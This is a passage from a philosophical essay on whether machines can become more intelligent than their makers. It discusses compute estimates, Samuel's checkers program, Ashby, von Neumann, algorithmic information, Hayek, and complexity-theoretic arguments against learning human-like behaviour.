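Machines have grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of a Memphis data centre updated in August 2026, estimates the site's capacity at 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second, equivalent to 1.112 million Nvidia H100 chips at about 2 × 10¹⁵ each. One such chip exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, and the whole site has about 2.2 million times that estimate. The site could do the work of 22,000 brains if each needs 10¹⁷ operations per second, or of about two if each needs 10²¹.

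These comparisons are rough. Epoch AI counts peak operations on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the numbers used in most scientific computing. Counting operations on 16-bit numbers instead would roughly halve the total. Real programs also rarely reach the peak.

The brain may still be much more energy-efficient than a computer. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or about 430 watts for every 10¹⁵ operations per second. A brain runs on 20 watts and, if Carlsmith's central estimate is right, does about twenty times as many operations per watt. That would make machine thinking more expensive, but it wouldn't limit how intelligent a machine could be.

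Carlsmith's figures make it hard to argue that machines fall short for lack of raw computing power. But the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, assumes that powerful enough computers could in principle do the brain's cognitive work. Landgrebe and Smith dispute that assumption, so the figures can't settle the argument with them.

### Why computing power isn't enough

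In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, four hundred times Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. It had the hardware, but nobody had written software that would let it do everything one person can do.

Modern AI systems get their software through training, which can take far more computation than running the finished system. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that played about 5 million games of Go in training. A person playing ten games a day would need almost 1,400 years to play as many.

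Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 10²⁴ operations by the age of thirty. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 language model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or five hundred times as many, but nobody thinks Grok 4 is five hundred times as intelligent as a thirty-year-old. The comparison favors the brain a little, because evolution had already shaped it before birth. But it does show that the same amount of computation can produce very different amounts of intelligence, depending on how the system learns.

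Better methods also get more out of the same computation. Epoch AI found that the cost of running language models at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips explain only part of the drop.

A system also needs memory and must move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of AI hardware that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents, by this measure, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

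## Can people build something more intelligent than themselves?

The belief that a maker must be greater than what it makes is much older than computers. Jack Ma's remark that computers can never surpass us because we made them is a recent version. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A cause cannot produce anything greater than itself.
2. If machines become intelligent, people will be the cause.
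3. So no machine can become more intelligent than people.

Unlike the ten-percent claim, the first premise has had serious defenders, and one mathematical theorem looks a lot like it.

### Descartes and the total cause

In the third of his *Meditations* (1641), the French philosopher René Descartes wrote that a total cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. He thought, for example, that only something at least as perfect as heat can make a cold object hot. He used the principle to argue that God exists. Descartes had an idea of an infinite being, and since he was finite, he concluded that only an infinite being could have put it in his mind.

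Descartes's scale of reality ranks infinite things above finite things, and finite things above their properties, as a stone ranks above its colour. A dull person and a brilliant one are both finite, so the scale doesn't put either above the other. But Descartes also applied the principle to cleverness. In the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) he imagined someone who has the idea of a very intricate machine, and held that the intricacy must have a source, such as a machine the person has seen, training in mechanics or unusual ingenuity.

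Descartes' principle applies only to a thing's total cause. A match can start a forest fire that releases far more energy than the match contained, because most of the energy was in the trees. Critics put a similar case to Descartes. People then believed that the sun, rain and earth produced flies, even though none of the three is alive. He replied that if flies have some perfection that sun, rain and earth lack, then these cannot be the total cause of flies.

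That reply saves the principle but leaves it useless as an argument against superintelligence. If only the maker counts as the cause, the match is a counterexample. If everything that contributes counts, the principle may be true, but the people who write an AI program are then only part of the cause of what it can do. The rest includes the training data, the electricity, the results of tests and several thousand years of other people's work.

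Evolution is an even harder case for anyone who thinks the maker's intelligence alone limits what it can make, because evolution had no intelligence and produced us. Someone who believes that God guided evolution can answer that the cause was greater than the effect. But then God is presumably also part of the total cause of whatever engineers build.

### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

In computing, the principle became the slogan that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in. Ada Lovelace had written something similar in 1843. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wanted people to drop the slogan entirely. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He pointed to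 programs that learned to play checkers (draughts) and were markedly better than the person who had written them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

Wiener did not think these programs were more intelligent than the people who wrote them. He thought machines could outdo people at a task without being more intelligent than them, and that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain was better.

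Arthur Samuel of IBM, the best-known checkers programmer, disagreed and published a reply in *Science* that September. In an extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

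Yet Wiener's best evidence was Samuel's own checkers program. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) had reported that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer in only 8 or 10 hours of playing time.

The program ran on an IBM 704. To choose a move, it looked at least three moves ahead, or further if a capture was pending, and gave each position it reached a score:

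score = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

Each t measures a feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each weight w sets how much that feature counts. The program added a separate term for having more pieces. It then worked backwards from the scores, assuming it would pick the branch with the highest score and its opponent would pick the one with the lowest.

Samuel's checkers program learned in two ways, one of which was memorization. It stored positions from earlier games with the scores it had calculated for them. Each stored score already took account of the next three moves, so when the program reached a stored position at the end of a three-move look-ahead, it was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played the opening very well but remained weak in the middle game. Samuel rated this version a better-than-average novice.

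The other way was to learn the weights. Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. During a game, Alpha compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was better, the features in Alpha's favour had probably deserved more weight, so it adjusted the weights. It also dropped features that seemed not to matter and tried others from a list of 38. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, and received Alpha's weights when Alpha won. When Alpha had failed to win about three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a drastic change meant to keep it from getting stuck.

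In the first test, Alpha started with 16 arbitrarily chosen features, all weighted equally, and played its first seven games extremely badly. By the last seven of 28 games it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player, though it still hadn't learned to win one standard ending with two kings against one. Samuel warned that the learning was erratic, though it was steadier in a second series of tests. He doesn't describe a match between himself and the program, so the claim that it outplayed him rests on his judgement and on Wiener's report.

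Samuel gave the program the rules, the look-ahead, the list of features and the learning procedure. He also set its goal by fixing in advance that having more pieces is good. He noted that if he had made having more pieces bad instead, the program would have got better at losing its pieces. But he didn't give it the weights, and he didn't know what they should be.

So the slogan is true if what a programmer "puts in" includes everything that follows from the program, even things he has never thought of and could not work out. But in that sense Samuel put in better checkers than he could play, and the slogan is no reason to doubt that someone could put in better physics than anyone can do. Samuel's reply to Wiener was also partly about whether machines have a will of their own, which a machine would not need in order to exceed its maker's abilities.

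Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still called Wiener's fears about automation largely unjustified. But in the same comments he criticised a 1952 article by Wiener for underestimating what computers would be able to do.

### Chance plus testing

In a 1952 paper called "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?", the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby suggested where a machine could get the extra skill that its designer didn't supply. He set aside machines that win only by looking further ahead than their designers, and asked whether a machine that looks no further ahead could develop a deeper strategy.

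Ashby thought a machine could outplay its designer. It would vary its way of playing at random, play many games and keep whatever won. Samuel's checkers program comes close to what Ashby described. Its ability to look many moves ahead may well have helped it against people, but it already had that ability when it was playing extremely badly, so much of the improvement must have come from the weights it learned.

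When Ashby presented the idea at a Macy conference on cybernetics in 1952, the computer engineer Julian Bigelow objected that a random source adds no information. Bigelow was right about the random source. A table of random numbers contains no information about chess, and a machine that changed its strategy at random and never checked the results would not improve.

The information comes from the checking. Suppose there are a million possible strategies, and only one of them beats the designer. Picking it out takes

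log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits

of information, or about twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers. The random source gives none of these answers, because it will propose any of the bad strategies just as readily as the good one. The answers come from the games. Most games rule out only one strategy, so a blind search may need hundreds of thousands of them, but by the end the machine has information about chess that its designer never had.

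The introduction to Ashby's *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his collected papers published in 1981, sums up the 1952 argument that the true designer of such a machine is the human designer together with the environment that sends it information. This is Descartes' total cause again, with the environment now a large part of it.

The same chapter reprints a later paper in which Ashby answered a critic who insisted that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. He compared this critic to a medieval engineer who says that no machine can put out more work than a man puts in. A stoker shovelling coal now keeps a whole factory running, and energy is still conserved, because the small effort of shovelling releases much more energy from the coal. Ashby thought selection worked the same way. If you know two plumbers and decide to call Green, you have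 made a one-bit choice. Your secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a choice of 15.6 bits.

Ashby had also built a small example, the homeostat, from four connected boxes, each with a needle that was supposed to rest in the middle. If someone changed the connections and the needles swung away, the machine tried new internal settings from a table of random numbers until the needles settled. There were about 300,000 combinations, and he had not worked out in advance which would work.

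Not every machine can exceed its designer. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* explains that a chess computer can become better than its programmer if it learns from its successes and failures, but not if the programmer has specified all the good moves.

The method also has two weaknesses. The first is that it can take too long. If a problem has a thousand parts with a hundred options each, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and no machine could try them all. Ashby replied that many real problems can be split into parts that a machine can solve separately. For this example, the machine would then need only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second. He gave reasons to hope that economic and political problems can be split this way, but he didn't prove it.

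The other weakness seems more serious to me than it did to Ashby's critics, and it concerns the test.

A machine that searches by random variation needs some way to recognise a solution. In checkers the test is whether it wins, and in the homeostat it was whether the needles settled near the centre. Nobody has an equally clear test for good political judgement, and without a test the machine can't select the better variations.

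### Can a machine build a more complicated machine?

Wiener and Ashby were interested in how well a machine performs. John von Neumann's 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* is about how complicated a machine can be, and it carefully states the worry that makers can only make things lesser than themselves.

Living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long stretches of evolution they have become more complicated. Von Neumann wanted to know what was wrong with an argument that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. According to the argument, if machine A builds machine B, then A must in some way contain a complete description of B, plus equipment to read the description and carry it out, so A should be more complicated than B.

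He imagined machines floating in a reservoir of spare parts, and described one with three components:

- a builder, which constructs whatever machine its instructions describe;
- a copier, which duplicates any set of instructions;
- a controller, which has the builder construct the new machine, has the copier duplicate the instructions, and then puts the duplicate into the new machine.

If this machine is given instructions that describe the builder, copier and controller, the builder makes a second set of all three. The copier duplicates the instructions, and the controller inserts the duplicate into the new set. The result is a complete copy of the original that can also reproduce.

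The machine uses the instructions in two ways. The builder carries them out, and the copier duplicates them without interpreting them. The instructions therefore don't have to include a description of themselves, and a description of that description, and so on for ever. Von Neumann compared them to a gene, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA.

The instructions can also describe an additional device, which the machine builds alongside its offspring. If a random change alters that part of the instructions, the machine still reproduces, but its descendants build a different device. A line of machines can therefore change over time without losing the ability to reproduce.

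Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build their equals or even "higher entities". He did not calculate that level or rigorously define complexity, and he described his results as very crude steps towards a theory.

He explained that a builder needs larger instructions to make something larger than itself, so the added complexity doesn't come from nowhere. The argument about makers is wrong because it leaves out these instructions. In evolution, better instructions come from random changes, most of them harmful, and the survival of the few that help. Ashby wanted to build this process into a machine.

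### A theorem about information

Mathematicians later found a precise way to measure how much information an object contains. An object's algorithmic information, K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has very little, because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

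Suppose a program p takes an input x and produces an output y. Then

K(y) ≤ K(p) + K(x) + c

The proof is short. One way to produce y is to take the shortest descriptions of p and x, reconstruct both, and run p on x. The constant c is the length of the instructions for doing this, and it is the same for every p and x. (The formula assumes that the computer can tell where one description ends and the next begins. Without that assumption, the bound needs a small extra term.)

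This is the best mathematical version of "nothing comes out that was not put in", and it is true. Someone could use it to argue that a superintelligence would contain more information than people can supply, so people can never build one.

The trouble is that K measures the length of a description, and a short description can be enough for great ability. Take somebody who knows the rules of noughts and crosses but plays badly and keeps falling for the same trap. This person can write a program of a few lines that assigns a value to any position:

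- if X has three in a row, the value is +1;
- if O has three in a row, the value is −1;
- if the board is full and nobody has won, the value is 0;
- otherwise, work out the value of every position that the next move could lead to, and take the highest if it is X's turn or the lowest if it is O's.

The program plays the move that leads to the best value for its side. It never loses, and it wins whenever its opponent's mistakes allow. Its author could have written it without knowing anything about traps or the value of the centre square. A complete table of its moves would cover several thousand positions but contain hardly more algorithmic information than the program, because the program can generate the table.

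The rules determine the best move in every position, but a person who knows the rules still needs time to work it out. Starting from an empty board, the program examines 549,946 positions, counting repeats, which takes a computer about a second. At ten seconds per position, a person with pencil and paper would need about two months without sleep.

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure for this in the 1980s. An object's *logical depth* is roughly how long a program close to the shortest possible one takes to produce it. An object can have little algorithmic information but great depth if a short program needs a long time to produce it. A machine that thinks for a long time can't increase K by much, but it can reach results that nobody has had the time to reach.

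Samuel's program gained skill in this way too. Alpha played Beta without a human opponent, and the results followed from the rules and procedures Samuel had written and the machine's arithmetic. The play improved even though very little new algorithmic information went in. Other systems take in new information from measurements, experiments or text, all of which the formula counts as part of the input. In both cases, the formula doesn't compare the output with what the programmer knows or can do.

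It does rule some things out. No program can work out how a coin landed in the next room unless its input contains some clue. Time is also a constraint. Samuel estimated that exploring every path through a game of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries even at three choices per billionth of a second. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues nevertheless proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. They used a cleverer search that could ignore most possible positions, and computers that had worked on the problem on and off since 1989.

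### "No human brain has ever done it"

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017) that a single human brain can't design an intelligence greater than its own. His evidence was that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has done so.

Chollet was arguing against the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than us at designing machines would design a still better one, which would do the same again, until human intelligence was far behind. In the same essay, Chollet wrote that civilisation as a whole, with its accumulated knowledge and tools, may eventually create AI more intelligent than any single human. So even if he was right about single brains, people together might still be able to build a superintelligence, just as they build airliners, which no one has built alone from scratch.

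The record is also weak evidence about what people will do in future. By 1902, billions of people had lived without building a powered aeroplane that could carry a pilot in controlled flight, yet the Wright brothers flew one the next year. Most of the people in Chollet's count never saw a computer, let alone tried to make one intelligent, so we can hardly say they tried and failed.

People have not yet built something more intelligent than themselves, but the chance of success we infer from that record depends on what we count as an attempt. Under Laplace's rule of succession, after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2). If each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived counts as one attempt, the next person's chance is about one in 100 billion. If each of the eight decades since the first electronic computers counts as one attempt,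 the chance for the next decade is one in ten. Neither figure is a sensible forecast.

Chollet also argued that a future AI would be no more able than a person to design something greater than itself, because it too would be a single mind that depended on a civilisation. This argument is less convincing if an intelligence explosion starts with thousands of copies of a program rather than one isolated program, since the copies could divide up the work and share what they learn, much as a civilisation does. Chollet thought that bottlenecks would still keep progress steady, and noted that science has not obviously sped up despite a huge increase in the number of scientists. He may be right, but this point concerns how fast AI will improve and doesn't set a limit on how far.

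Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, published a reply that December. He accepted that people depend on their civilisation, but pointed out that a chimpanzee raised in the same civilisation doesn't become a scientist, so the brain makes a large difference too. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and within days surpassed the skill human players had built up over many centuries. This is good evidence that a machine doesn't always need a civilisation's help, but weaker evidence about science, where attempts often don't end in a clear win or loss that a program can learn from.

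Chollet has since become more optimistic about how soon machines will match people. In December 2024 an OpenAI model called o3 did far better than earlier models on ARC-AGI, his test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. He called the result an important advance, though he didn't think o3 had reached human-level general intelligence. A few weeks later he co-founded Ndea, a company that aims to build AGI. His optimism is consistent with his 2017 argument, which didn't rule out superhuman AI.

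The science fiction writer Ted Chiang defended a similar position in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", an essay for *The New Yorker* (2021). He agreed that people have become better at solving problems, but credited this to tools such as writing and numerals, which many people developed over many generations. He doubted that one mind, human or artificial, could do the same for itself.

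Chiang's best example is a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions a computer can run. Some compilers produce fast programs but are slow themselves. Since a compiler is also a program, programmers can use it to compile its own code, which produces a faster version of the same compiler. The improvement stops after this one round instead of growing into an explosion. The faster version translates more quickly, but its translations are no better, so using it to compile the same code again produces the same compiler.

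The example of Chiang's compiler shows that a program can improve itself once and then stop. The compiler stops because it only applies a fixed set of methods. Programmers have been improving compilers since the 1950s by inventing new methods, measuring how fast the resulting programs run and keeping the methods that help. An AI that could invent and test methods as well as those programmers would not have to stop where Chiang's compiler does.

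## Must we understand intelligence before we can build it?

Some people think that ignorance of how minds work will stop us from building a superintelligence. Their argument has three steps:

1. Nobody can build a mind without understanding minds.
2. Human minds cannot understand themselves.
3. So human beings cannot build a mind, let alone one better than their own.

The conclusion follows only if "understand" means the same thing in both premises. A clockmaker understands clocks well enough to make one without knowing where every atom is. Even if nobody can build a mind without knowing the general principles, and nobody will ever know a brain in every detail, people might still be able to build a mind.

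### Can a brain understand itself?

The best-known version of the claim that minds cannot understand themselves comes from George Pugh's book *The Biological Origin of Human Values* (1977). Pugh credited his father, the physicist Emerson Pugh, with the remark that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. The remark assumes, without argument, that as brains become more complex, the difficulty of understanding them always increases faster than their ability to understand.

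The economist Friedrich Hayek tried to give a reason in *The Sensory Order* (1952). He thought of the brain as a system that classifies nerve impulses, treating some as alike and others as different, and explains things by building models from these classes. He argued that anything that classifies must be more complex than the things it classifies.

A machine that sorts objects by length must be able to respond differently to many lengths, though each object has only one. If the objects instead have n yes-or-no properties, n answers describe any one of them, but the machine may have to tell apart 2ⁿ kinds of object. With 20 properties, that is about a million kinds. Hayek also described a calculator whose highest number is 999,999,999. There are 500 million ways to reach that total by adding two different numbers, almost as many ways to reach the total below it, and so on, so the number of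 sums the calculator can do is far greater than the highest number it can show.

Hayek concluded that a human brain can never fully explain its own workings. A more complex brain might explain ours, but it couldn't fully explain itself either. Lewis (2017) reads this as an argument about computation that didn't depend on minds having properties that their parts lack.

The proof has a gap, because Hayek measured an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to, but a classifier's by the number of kinds of object it can tell apart. A box with 20 on-off switches has 20 properties as an object, but its switches can be set in about a million ways. A second, identical box can record any state of the first, so a device can classify things exactly as complex as itself. Hayek's case is stronger for explanation than for classification, because a brain that explained another brain would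 also have to work out how each part would behave in other circumstances. His conclusion is still plausible, since nobody could keep track of 10¹⁴ synapses in their head.

But Hayek distinguished a complete explanation from what he called an explanation of the principle. Physicists know how waves form and travel, but will probably never predict the shape of a particular ocean wave. Most people understand clocks and steam engines this way too, and Hayek thought we could understand the brain in the same way.

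Hayek accepted that minds can't fully understand themselves, but he thought that knowing the principle they work on might be enough to build one. He wrote that his result "does not exclude the logical possibility" that people who knew this principle could build a machine that fully reproduced what the brain does and could even predict it. He compared this to building a calculator, whose makers know the principles it works on but not the answers it will give.

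Hayek's limit also applies to a single brain working alone. *Science and The Sensory Order* extends his theory to science as a whole, which it treats as a classifying system whose knowledge is more than the sum of individual contributions. If that is right, the scientific community might be complex enough, by Hayek's own rule, to explain a brain even if no scientist could hold the whole explanation in mind, just as a team can build something that none of its members fully understands.

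More recent work uses computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) describes proofs by Patricia Rich and colleagues about a fictional scientist, Dr Conjectura. She has data on how a mind behaves and some knowledge of its inner workings, and wants a reasonably short explanation that fits. Rich and colleagues proved that finding one is intractable, which roughly means that any method guaranteed to work in every case would take impossibly long on large cases.

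In *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue that under certain conditions nobody could explain the mind in terms of the brain, even if the mind is entirely physical. In *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, Ozkirli (2025) extends this argument to explain why neuroscientists have found so few reliable links between measurements of the brain and behaviour.

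All of this makes it more believable that we'll never completely explain the mind, but it doesn't show that we need a complete explanation to build intelligence.

### Do engineers need a mathematical model of the mind?

Landgrebe and Smith think that builders need a theory of intelligence, or at least equations. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that no computer can be intelligent, because nobody can write down an adequate mathematical model of the system that makes people intelligent.

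In *Why AI will never rule the world*, a Digital Trends interview about the book, Landgrebe pointed out that biologists have no complete model of even the most primitive bacterial cell. He accepted that if we perfectly understood every molecule in the brain, we could probably describe it in equations and replicate it on a computer, but he thinks nobody will ever write those equations. Smith added that we will probably never have the imaging equipment to see most of what happens at the finest levels of the brain. Landgrebe also thinks physics has succeeded partly because great physicists choose the few problems that suit mathematics.

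He may well be right about the brain, but computers might still run the equations even if nobody can write them. A trained neural network, for example, is a mathematical function that nobody could have written by hand. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that such a function isn't an adequate model of a human being, but that objection matters only if a machine has to copy people to be intelligent.

Landgrebe told Digital Trends that when customers used to ask why he didn't build chatbots, he would answer "because they won't work", since nobody could properly model that kind of system. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, there was still no mathematical model of human conversation. Developers had trained a very large network on a very large amount of text. Landgrebe could still insist that chatbots don't converse as people do, and they certainly make mistakes that people wouldn't. But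 they became useful without the kind of model he thought they needed.

People also create complex systems that they can't model, such as cities, economies and the internet. Landgrebe and Smith might answer that economies grow out of the decisions of millions of people and nobody engineers them. That is a fair distinction, but training a network is in some ways more like growing something than designing it.

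### A proof that learning cannot work

If nobody can write down the rules of human thought, the obvious alternative is for a program to learn them from examples. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that this is also infeasible.

They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so they don't deny that a machine could think in principle. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She has perfect data, which consist of situations paired with things people do in them, and she can draw as many examples as she likes. She can also use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

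Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of things a human might do in that situation, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a human might choose any of ten, random guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time. Dr Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a small margin, ε, and her method only has to find such a program with some small probability. The margin and the probability can both shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

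Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and prove that it is intractable. A method is tractable if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the number of bits used to describe a situation. For 100-bit situations, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. At a billion steps per second, the second method would take about 40 trillion years, and real situations take far more than 100 bits to describe.

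The proof connects Dr Ingenia's task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, fast program gets every label right or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. They must find out which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that solved AI-by-Learning. Anyone could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

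1. Give the method the labelled strings, as if the strings were situations and the labels were human behaviour.
2. Run it several times and collect the programs it finds.
3. Test each program on new strings.
4. If the best one clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If none does, there isn't one.

This would be a fast solution to a problem that has none, so the fast learning method can't exist.

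Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that building a human-like mind is possible in principle but infeasible in practice, and that any AI system made in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They think current systems look human only because researchers don't test them hard enough. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because if engineers could make the pieces and put them together quickly, they would have a fast method for making the whole, which they consider infeasible.

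### Which data does the proof cover?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found what looks like a serious flaw in the proof. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof, published his criticism in 2026.

The criticism concerns the source of Dr Ingenia's examples, which van Rooij and colleagues call the distribution 𝒟. When they introduce the problem, 𝒟 describes how humans behave. But the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source, as long as a reasonably fast program could generate them. A method that learned human behaviour very well might fail completely on those strings. The steps above work only if Dr Ingenia's method can learn from *any* such source, and the appendix to the proof assumes that it learns "regardless of the distribution". So the proof shows that no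 fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s, but it leaves open whether a fast method can learn how people behave.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure. People who play chess mostly make legal moves, and people who speak English mostly follow its grammar. By contrast, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that a learner has no pattern to find. The proof covers sources like hash functions, and nobody has shown that people behave like them.

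Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would imply that a computer can't learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. A neural network learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even imply that a computer can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones, because the mathematics doesn't depend on the examples being human behaviour.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that they made Dr Ingenia's job easier than any real engineer's, so the real job must be at least as hard. They did make it easier in several ways, such as by giving her perfect data, but they also made it harder by requiring a method that works on every source. The difficulty of her job is therefore not a reliable minimum for the difficulty of the real one.

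Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour may be unlearnable because people can follow complicated procedures, such as encryption, with pencil and paper. Guerzhoy agrees that no program could learn to predict messages that somebody encrypts with a secret random key. But another person couldn't predict them either, so human-level intelligence hardly requires it. And if the data include the steps people write down as they work, learning may become much easier.

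A repaired proof would also have to deal with the assumptions built into learning methods. The network that succeeded on ImageNet had a structure that suits natural images, and some other structure may suit human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that no such structure exists.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further and argues that complexity theory sets no practical limits on AI, because the theory's results are mainly about fully general solutions. This is too sweeping, since encryption works only because some problems, including the particular ones it uses, take too long to solve. But anyone who applies a complexity result to AI has to show that the problem AI faces is one of the hard ones.

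Even if the proof were flawless, it would have limited bearing on superintelligence, because Dr Ingenia succeeds only if her program does what a human might do. A machine that found a cure no doctor would have thought of would fail her test in that situation. Strong chess programs often play moves that no grandmaster would consider, and win because of them.

### Building without understanding

The simplest objection to the claim that we must understand minds before we can build them is that evolution produced them through a process that involved no understanding. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because evolution had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms. Someone could reasonably say that people need understanding to make up for having much less time.

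Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses evolution differently. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures with human language. If producing such creatures is computationally intractable, then either something extremely unlikely happened here or computer scientists are wrong about which problems are intractable. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, but nobody has proved it. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the computer scientists than to accept that something so unlikely happened.

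I think he is a bit too quick to dismiss the possibility that the evolution of intelligence was an unlikely event. Even if intelligent life arises on only one planet in a trillion trillion, its inhabitants will find that evolution succeeded on theirs, because the planets where it failed have no one to notice. Evolution shows that minds can arise without a designer who understands them, but we can't infer from our own case how often it produces them.

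People have built many things before they understood them. Thomas Newcomen had a working steam engine by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of how heat engines do work. The theory later helped engineers build much better engines, but they didn't need it to build the first ones.

Neural networks are a more relevant example. Their developers know how training works, because they wrote the program that does it. But they don't know in advance what the billions of weights will end up doing, and can't fully work it out afterwards, even though they can read and change every weight, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. *Complexity-theoretic limits on ANN reverse-engineering* questions the common belief that this access offers a shortcut to understanding, and applies complexity theory to the questions that researchers ask about networks. If networks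 turn out to be as hard to explain as brains, that would count against the argument that we can't build what we can't explain, because people have already built the networks.

Developers therefore have roughly what Hayek called an explanation of the principle. A designer needed no more than that to build Ashby's machines, which kept whatever settings worked. The results AI systems produce can also be hard to understand, and some systems have written proofs that mathematicians cannot yet read.

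These examples show that people often build things without fully understanding them, though none is a superintelligence, so they can't prove that people will build one this way. Anyone who thinks minds are an exception needs a reason specific to minds. The best reason is probably that developers have to recognise intelligence to train for it, and might not recognise a kind far beyond their own. But recognising something usually takes less understanding than making it. A football fan can tell which of two strikers is better without being able to play like either of them or explain how they do it.

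### "We have no idea how to create such machines"

Newport, the computer scientist who thinks many key innovations are still missing, made a more modest claim in September 2026. He wrote of superintelligent machines that "we have no idea how to create such machines", and added that we don't even know whether they are possible. He also thinks making language models bigger won't be nearly enough.

This claim is about what people know now. If true, it is a good reason to doubt anyone who promises superintelligence by a particular year, but it doesn't show that nobody will ever find a way to build it. Newport doesn't say that it does, since he doesn't know whether superintelligence is possible.

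Whether it is true that we have no idea how to build superintelligence depends on what counts as having an idea. Nobody has a method known to produce it, but AI companies have methods they hope will lead there, such as training models by trial and error on harder and harder tasks. If we really have no idea, it is also hard to be confident about how far away superintelligence is, because we can't say whether it will take two more innovations or twenty.

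Newport also criticizes companies that expect their models to start an intelligence explosion. He calls this idea a "rhetorical crutch" that dates from the 1960s and lets people avoid the technical details. He has a point, because a plan to leave the hard part to a future machine is no evidence that the machine will manage it. But the plan doesn't require people to understand superintelligence first, so their present ignorance alone doesn't show that the plan will fail.

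## Is creativity something no machine can have?

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people know how to order it to perform. Many people who think machines can't be creative still begin with this remark. Whether they are right matters for superintelligence, because a machine that never had a new idea couldn't far exceed the best scientists, however fast it worked.

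Lovelace accepted that the engine might produce something new. She thought that running formulas through it would help people understand them in new ways, and so help science indirectly. She also suggested that people might invent arbitrary mathematical laws and use the engine to get numbers from them that they would never have thought of obtaining, though she expected this to have little practical use. In either case, the ideas would come from the person giving the orders.

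### Turing's replies

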